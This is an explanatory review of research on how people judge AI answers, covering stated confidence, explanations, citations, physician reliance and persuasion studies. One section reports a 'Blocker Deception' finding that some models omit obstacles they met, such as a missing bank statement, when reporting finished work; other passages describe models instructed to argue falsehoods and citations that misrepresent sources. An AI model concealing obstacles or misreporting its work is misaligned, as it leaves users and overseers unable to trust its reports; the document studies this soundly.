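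The problem is worst in models small enough to run on a laptop. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) report nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

### What people infer from an explanation

Most users never ask for a percentage, but read the reply and judge for themselves how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such judgments with the models' internal confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from high school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions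 with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

The researchers measured calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. For discrimination, they compared every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Ana and Ben, the invented users from the first section, both have a calibration error of zero, but Ana scores 50% on discrimination and Ben scores 79%, counting ties as half.

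| Model and measure | Model's internal confidence | People who read ordinary explanations | People who read wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
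| PaLM 2, discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, the *calibration gap*, the amount by which people's calibration error exceeded the model's, was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini. The *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well the models and people told right answers from wrong ones, was between 14 and 19 points for all three models. People were only slightly better than chance, while the models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

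The choice of questions probably inflated the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions from across the whole range of internal confidence, so the set was unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A person who judged the model by its usual performance would have looked overconfident. This problem doesn't apply in the same way to the discrimination gap, which doesn't depend on people's average confidence.

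In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the answer was the same. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence that length made no difference to it.

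To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" where internal confidence was 65% or lower. The results are in the last column of the table. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. For GPT-3.5, though, the average result over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result for ordinary explanations on both measures.

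Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to pick a better one. The warning would be more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

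Another 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim, Liao and colleagues, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's replies opened with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

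### When the confidence is misleading

If people follow an AI's stated confidence, misplaced confidence can do harm. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026) by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

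On eight "calibrated" puzzles, right advice came with a high-confidence label and wrong advice with a low-confidence one. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on these puzzles, but by only 2 points on the seven where the labels were reversed. The remaining five puzzles had a medium label.

The reversed labels misled both people who had started with the right answer and people who had started with a wrong one. Those who had started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice if the advice came with high confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they switched.

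The 18-point difference compares two extremes. Real calibration is less clear-cut, since a well-calibrated system that claims 30% confidence is still right three times in ten. The calibrated and miscalibrated cases also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result. More worryingly, participants followed the confidence labels even though each of them saw good and bad labels mixed together, and the labels were misleading almost as often as they were helpful.

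An earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested less extreme miscalibration. It had 126 people identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups differed only in the AI's stated confidence, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

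Warning people didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues told a second group of 126 whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2-point rise without the warning. Someone who knows that a model overstates its confidence by ten points still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong.

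### Asking again

Asking the same question in a new conversation gives a user evidence that doesn't depend on the model's tone. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Of its 20 errors, ten are guesses, such as an invented date, and ten are things it has learned wrongly. The user asks everything a second time, with these invented results:

| First answer | Same answer again | Different answer |
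|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong because the model guessed | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong because the model learned it wrongly | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 87 | 13 |

If the second answer differs, the chance that the first was right falls from 80% to 31% (4 of 13), but if it matches, the chance rises only to 87% (76 of 87). Asking ten more times might reveal the remaining guesses, but the model would repeat the ten learned errors every time.

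Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is less informative than asking the question again in a new one, whether the model changes its answer or repeats it, because the second reply depends on the first and on the user's hint of doubt.

### Asking a second model

A second model can catch errors that the first one always repeats, as long as it doesn't make them too. The value of agreement depends on how often the two give the same wrong answer:

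chance that an agreed answer is right = both right / (both right + same wrong answer)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on four. When a question has many possible wrong answers, two wrong models will seldom give the same one. If their wrong answers match one time in ten, an answer they agree on has a 99% chance of being right (64 of 64.4). On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so the chance that an agreed answer is right falls to 94% (64 of 68).

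Now suppose that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Each is still right on 80 of the 100, but both are wrong on 15, and on 12 of those they give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 75, so when they agree, the answer has an 86% chance of being right (75 of 87). That is only six points higher than the 80% chance with one model. A third model with the same weaknesses would add even less.

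Models from different companies are likely to share some errors because they are trained on much of the same public text, including its common misconceptions and outdated rules. If they search the web, they may also find the same bad page. The user can cause a shared error too, by leaving out details. Two models that receive the one-line question about ibuprofen and "blood pressure pills" may both give advice that suits most patients, but their agreement is no evidence that it suits someone with poor kidney function. Pasting the first model's answer into the second also weakens the test, because the second may build on that answer.

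### Obstacles that a model leaves out

Models also carry out long tasks and report on their own work, and these reports can mislead by omission. Suppose a model has to add up a year's spending from 12 monthly bank statements and can't open the one for March. It might total the other 11 and report that it has finished, without mentioning March.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of its newest models, has a section called "Blocker Deception" on models that don't disclose obstacles they met. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If a model adds up 12 monthly statements but can't open one and doesn't say so, asking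 how confident it is in the total might not reveal the omission, since the sum of the other 11 could be correct. A user would do better to ask which files it couldn't open, and to check that the total includes all 12 months.

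## Do explanations and citations help people spot wrong answers?

An explanation or a link gives a reader something to check besides the model's tone. In experiments, explanations mostly made people accept more answers, including wrong ones. Links to sources did more to help people reject wrong answers, but most people never opened the links. A source that seems to support a wrong answer can make the error harder to catch.

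An *explanation* here means the detail that a model gives to support its answer. It may not describe how the model reached that answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, got four right and four wrong. Some replies gave only the answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

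The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of questions people got right overall.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
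| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

Without sources, an explanation raised people's agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6, so accuracy improved slightly. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to a reply that already had sources reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points.

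Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. On the question about Brazil, for example, Theta wrongly answered "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred on three particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

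### How often people open a source

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

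Other studies found that people checked even less. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of sources, the highest rate of any system tested. Users were still satisfied with the answers, even when a system's references were less accurate.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random citations, which were links the system had found for other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust in the answers, although relevant ones raised it more. One citation had about as much effect as five.

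Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), although checking only required hovering over a number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing an unconvincing address may also have lowered their trust.

One remedy is to show the evidence next to the answer, so that readers don't have to leave the page. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people used sources more when the evidence was built into the page, for example under a drop-down button.

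### Physicians and cited passages

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed physicians the evidence directly. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin disease. It searches a collection of clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. It then passes the ten best passages to a language model, which answers and lists the passages it used. The experiment used Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind today's best models.

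Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and none reconsidered the questions without CORA's help, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the citations. The experiment also used only questions for which CORA had rated its search results sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

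Physicians' ratings of CORA's citations were a useful guide to its accuracy. Three physicians rated the citations on each of 192 questions. When at least two found a supporting passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The ratings may partly reflect what the physicians already knew, since they could see CORA's answer as they judged the passages. Chanda and colleagues told them to ignore whether they thought the answer was correct, but that is hard to do.

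Overall, the physicians' RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR was 64.6%. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that a citation supported the advice:

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

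Physicians who saw no support for the advice were good at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected two thirds of the right advice. Those who saw support switched to wrong advice in 15 of 23 cases, almost as readily as they switched to right advice.

The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17% to 53%. The interval for physicians who saw no support is 79% to 100%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

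A more serious problem is that Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supporting citations at random. A physician may have marked a wrong answer's citation as supporting because they already found the answer convincing. That conviction would then explain both the rating and the switch, and the citation itself might have had little effect. To settle this, the researchers propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic, and with no passages at all.

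### Explanations of problems that people can't solve

The physicians knew their subject. Palod and colleagues studied people who didn't, the high school graduates from the first section who judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four more groups of 25 each saw a different kind of explanation, including R1's *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. These are the approximate shares of answers that each group accepted:

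| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase *false trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% among those who saw an argument for the answer. With either traces or one-sided arguments, people accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones.

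People did best when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Asking a model to argue against its own answer takes little effort, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works.

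People's sense of having understood an explanation was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, and 55.8% of those judgements were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they were more sceptical, and 66.7% of their judgements were right.

### Reasoning traces and self-assessment

Many chat products now show a summary of the model's reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the reasoning helps people solve problems and judge how well they have done. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that answered five of them correctly. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and had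 to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Average score out of 10 | Average estimate of own score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Summary of reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 |
| Full reasoning trace | 5.46 | 7.91 |

All three groups overestimated their scores, by between 1.7 and 2.4 problems. They were little better than chance at telling which of their own answers were right, with discrimination of 56% to 59% (chance is 50%).

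The group that saw full traces may have scored poorly because it used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, as GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, but the models may have handled participants' follow-up questions differently. The comparison between answers alone and answers with reasoning summaries is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but made no measurable difference to scores. The group that saw no reasoning also overestimated its score, so reasoning traces aren't the main cause of overconfidence.

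### Less trust, but no more editing

If explanations make people too trusting, a display that points out weak claims might make them more careful. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one for researchers. It breaks a model's answer into individual claims, matches each to evidence in the source papers, and marks any without support. It also lists points the papers make that the answer leaves out.

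Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two model-written texts about missions to Mars. They used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, an ordinary display that linked the answers to passages in the papers. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed the text no more than they did with the ordinary display. On a scale where 1 means that the person left the model's draft untouched, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary display.

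Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new display in limited time left participants with little energy for editing, and participants did rate PaperTrail as harder to use. Reliance was also measured poorly for this purpose, because the study counted changed words. Someone who corrected one badly wrong number would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing. Participants' doubts didn't lead them to rewrite more, but they may still have corrected more errors.

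### When checking costs less than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people overrely on AI because checking its answers often isn't worth the effort. On this view, an explanation helps when it makes checking an answer take much less effort than solving the problem.

If a model's answers are wrong one time in five and acting on a wrong one wastes 30 minutes, a check that catches every error saves six minutes per answer on average. If a person would need 20 minutes to solve the problem alone, doing so just to check the answer isn't worthwhile. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it takes two minutes to check, but not if it takes ten. If the problem takes only two minutes to solve, the person can check the answer without an explanation. And if a wrong answer wastes three hours, a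 check saves 36 minutes on average, so even spending 20 minutes solving the problem without an explanation is worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route on the maze. On large mazes, which take a long time to solve, the highlighting led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. It made no measurable difference on small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, didn't help. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. When the display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw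 this version.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly concludes from earlier experiments on AI advice that explanations are useful only as far as they help a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy.

Much of the newer evidence fits this account. People could refute Theta's reply about Brazil with one division, and they agreed less often with self-contradictory replies. The high school graduates couldn't check R1's chemistry, so an argument for an answer could only persuade them. Following a model's reasoning on a law school problem takes about as much effort as solving it, and summaries of that reasoning didn't raise scores. PaperTrail offered more evidence but was harder to use.

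Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted, and found, that people overrely less when explanations are easier to check. Fernandes and colleagues present their full reasoning traces as a test of this account, but they describe it as predicting the reverse, that explanations which take effort to read will reduce misplaced reliance. The poor results with long traces therefore support the account, if they bear on it at all.

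CORA's results are harder to explain by the effort of checking alone. The physicians had the relevant sentences highlighted and had to rate every passage, so they had already done most of the checking. They still abandoned correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support wrong advice.

In the mazes, whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would find the error. But a language model's wrong answer can come with an explanation that has no visible flaw, or with a passage about the right disease that doesn't settle the question. This difference matters more than how much effort checking takes, because an easy check helps only if a wrong answer is likely to fail it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and making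 this a standard measure of the model's quality.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) uses Kim and colleagues' results to distinguish features that make an answer easier to verify from features that only make it look more authoritative. A link can help readers verify an answer if they open it, but it can harm those who don't, because it can only make the answer look more authoritative to them.

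### What a citation can show

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because it doesn't say what the model claims, or because what it says is wrong.

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. In *GhostCite* (2026), the rate ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 newer and older models. Readers often skip this check. In the *GhostCite* survey of researchers, 87% said they always verify references from AI, but 42% admitted to copying reference data without checking it.

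Asking a model to confirm a reference is a poor way to check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses 489,283 chatbot replies and the users' responses to them, notes that such a request can send the user back to the system that made the claim. In *GhostCite*, 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invented, and were right only 38% of the time even with web search, which is worse than guessing. Today's best models may do better, but a reader can look up a title in less than a minute.

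Products that search the web usually cite real pages, but those pages don't always support the claims. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave 11,200 real questions to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. It found that 30.6% misrepresented the source. In most of these cases, the claim was absent from the page. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. GPT-4o mini, an older model, judged the citations, but it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 200.

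Finding the right document isn't always enough to confirm a citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could verify legal citations and found that they accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page. A lawyer who confirms only that the case exists would miss the same error.

A source can also support a false claim. An outdated guideline or a mistaken textbook could do so, although Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of citations to come from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to cite worse ones. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources but cited an unsuitable one only 8.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% and cited an unsuitable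 one 30.1% of the time.

Even a true claim from a good source may not answer the reader's question. A hospital's website might correctly say that ibuprofen carries less risk with some blood pressure medicines than with others, but that should not reassure someone who takes the same two tablets as the nurse in the first section.

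## Do people notice when a model is unreliable?

In experiments, people went on relying on a bad model unless someone told them which of its answers were wrong, although they resisted wrong advice somewhat more than right advice. The researchers made their models fail much more often than current ones do on most questions, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to errors than of how much harm those errors do in ordinary use.

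### Following right and wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give a short rationale and either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. In the first of three experiments, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

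People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never consulted it.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

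That count probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one most likely to occur to people on their own, and people without the chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought "10 cents" and then read it in the chat would count as surrendering, although the chatbot had only confirmed their mistake. The experiment didn't record people's answers before they saw the chatbot's, so nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it compares people who got wrong advice with people who got none.

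Participants showed little sign of noticing how often the chatbot was wrong. Those with access to it were more confident in their answers than those without (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3%), and their confidence didn't fall measurably if they happened to get more wrong advice.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with it. Part of the drop came from people running out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. People with the time limit consulted the chatbot about as often as the others, and were not measurably worse at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

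In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

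The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped, because people received them together. The combination also raised accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, which suggests that people simply tried harder. Even with both, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, 19 percentage points fewer than without it.

### Learning from a model's record

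*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested feedback without payment. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they chose whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got only 49% right, about the same as guessing.

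Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in that last conversation.

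| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Model had always been right | Model had been right half the time | Model had never been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: person unsure, model right half the time | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: person unsure, model right half the time | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: person sure and right, model wrong | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: person sure and right, model wrong | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
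| 4: person sure, model right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback followed a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but the record made no measurable difference to people who got none. The 10-point gap in favor of the consistently wrong model in the third experiment could easily be chance, since only 97 people had conversations without feedback. That experiment is still the best evidence that feedback matters, because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, while the first two ran at different times with different students.

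Feedback had taught these people to trust the model. Its answer to that last question was always wrong, so the 67% figure is the share who were misled into giving up a right answer. Their average confidence in that right answer had been about 95%.

Their decision was still reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and each of these participants had just learned from the feedback that they had made two such mistakes. The model had been right four times out of four, so it seemed more reliable than their own confidence.

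Feedback didn't always stop people from relying on an unreliable model. In the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer of a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. They were unsure of their own answers, so about 40% might have switched by chance. These participants rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so many of them relied on a model they didn't trust.

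### Noticing an error without blaming the model

People can notice that a claim is wrong without concluding that its source is unreliable. In the third experiment, people who got no feedback switched to the model's answer in 81% of their early disagreements when it argued for the truth, and in 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet in the last conversation, they followed the consistently wrong model at least as often as the consistently right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to decide that the model was a bad adviser.

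The design also removed a clue that people might use in ordinary life. Someone who knows a subject would find that a bad model contradicts them more often than a good one. In these experiments, the model disagreed with each participant on two of the first four questions, whatever its record. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people could judge advisers' accuracy without feedback, partly from clues of this kind. So the new experiments don't rule out that people can identify a bad model by asking it questions they already know the answers to.

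Models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, but this helps people less when they ask about things they don't know. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that the advantage was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answers, but only about one point among those who were 50% confident.

A larger study of persuasion also found no consistent advantage for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, although large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. Later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling a model to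 use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

In both studies the researchers told the models to persuade. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake has no such instruction, so the results may look worse than everyday use. But Jones and colleagues point out that a model might be more convincing when its error is unintentional.

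### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people often trusted a new adviser before it had proved itself. In their fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Nobody was told which, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50%.

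After four conversations in which GPT-5 was right every time, the figure was 90%, not significantly higher. After a mixed record, it was 55%. Feedback mainly lowered people's reliance on a model that made mistakes, so without feedback their reliance stayed high.

A good record didn't measurably help the human advisers. People switched to the advisers' answers 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. This may be because the advisers often explained right answers badly. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.

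Conversation also makes a model more persuasive. In the third experiment, people switched to a wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating the answer. A conversation contains arguments as well as a friendly manner, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study by Liao and Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think a conversational style weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Such a style can therefore remove a prejudice that would have protected people from a bad answer.

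### Which subjects provide feedback

If people start out trusting a model and lose that trust mainly when they learn of its errors, how long they trust an unreliable model depends largely on how soon they learn of them. A programmer may find out within minutes that code doesn't run, while someone given the wrong opening hours for a shop finds out when they get there.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is often slower or less clear than this. Financial, dietary and career advice may take years to prove right or wrong. A job application or business decision can fail for many reasons other than a model's suggestions. Questions about history, politics or relationships may never get a decisive answer.

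Some feedback is misleading. Suppose a model tells people that a combination of medicines is safe when it harms one in 50 of those who take it. The other 49 will conclude from experience that the advice was good, although it was wrong for them too, and they might trust the model more the next time they ask about a medicine.

Even with prompt and accurate feedback, users can distinguish models from a few answers only if the models differ a lot in accuracy. If a user checks ten answers from each of two models, one right 95% of the time and the other 50%, the weaker model will make at least three errors about 95% of the time, and the stronger one only about 1% of the time. Ten answers are usually enough to tell them apart. But a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of making no errors in ten answers, compared with 60% for one that is right 95% of the time. Ten correct answers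 in a row would therefore be weak evidence that a user had found the better of two good models.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

A person who doesn't know whether to believe a model can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to a model makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

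The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. In the first experiment, participants who could consult the model live declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for those without it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so a second experiment used recordings of its wrong answers. The rates were then 3% with the model's answers and 44% without them.

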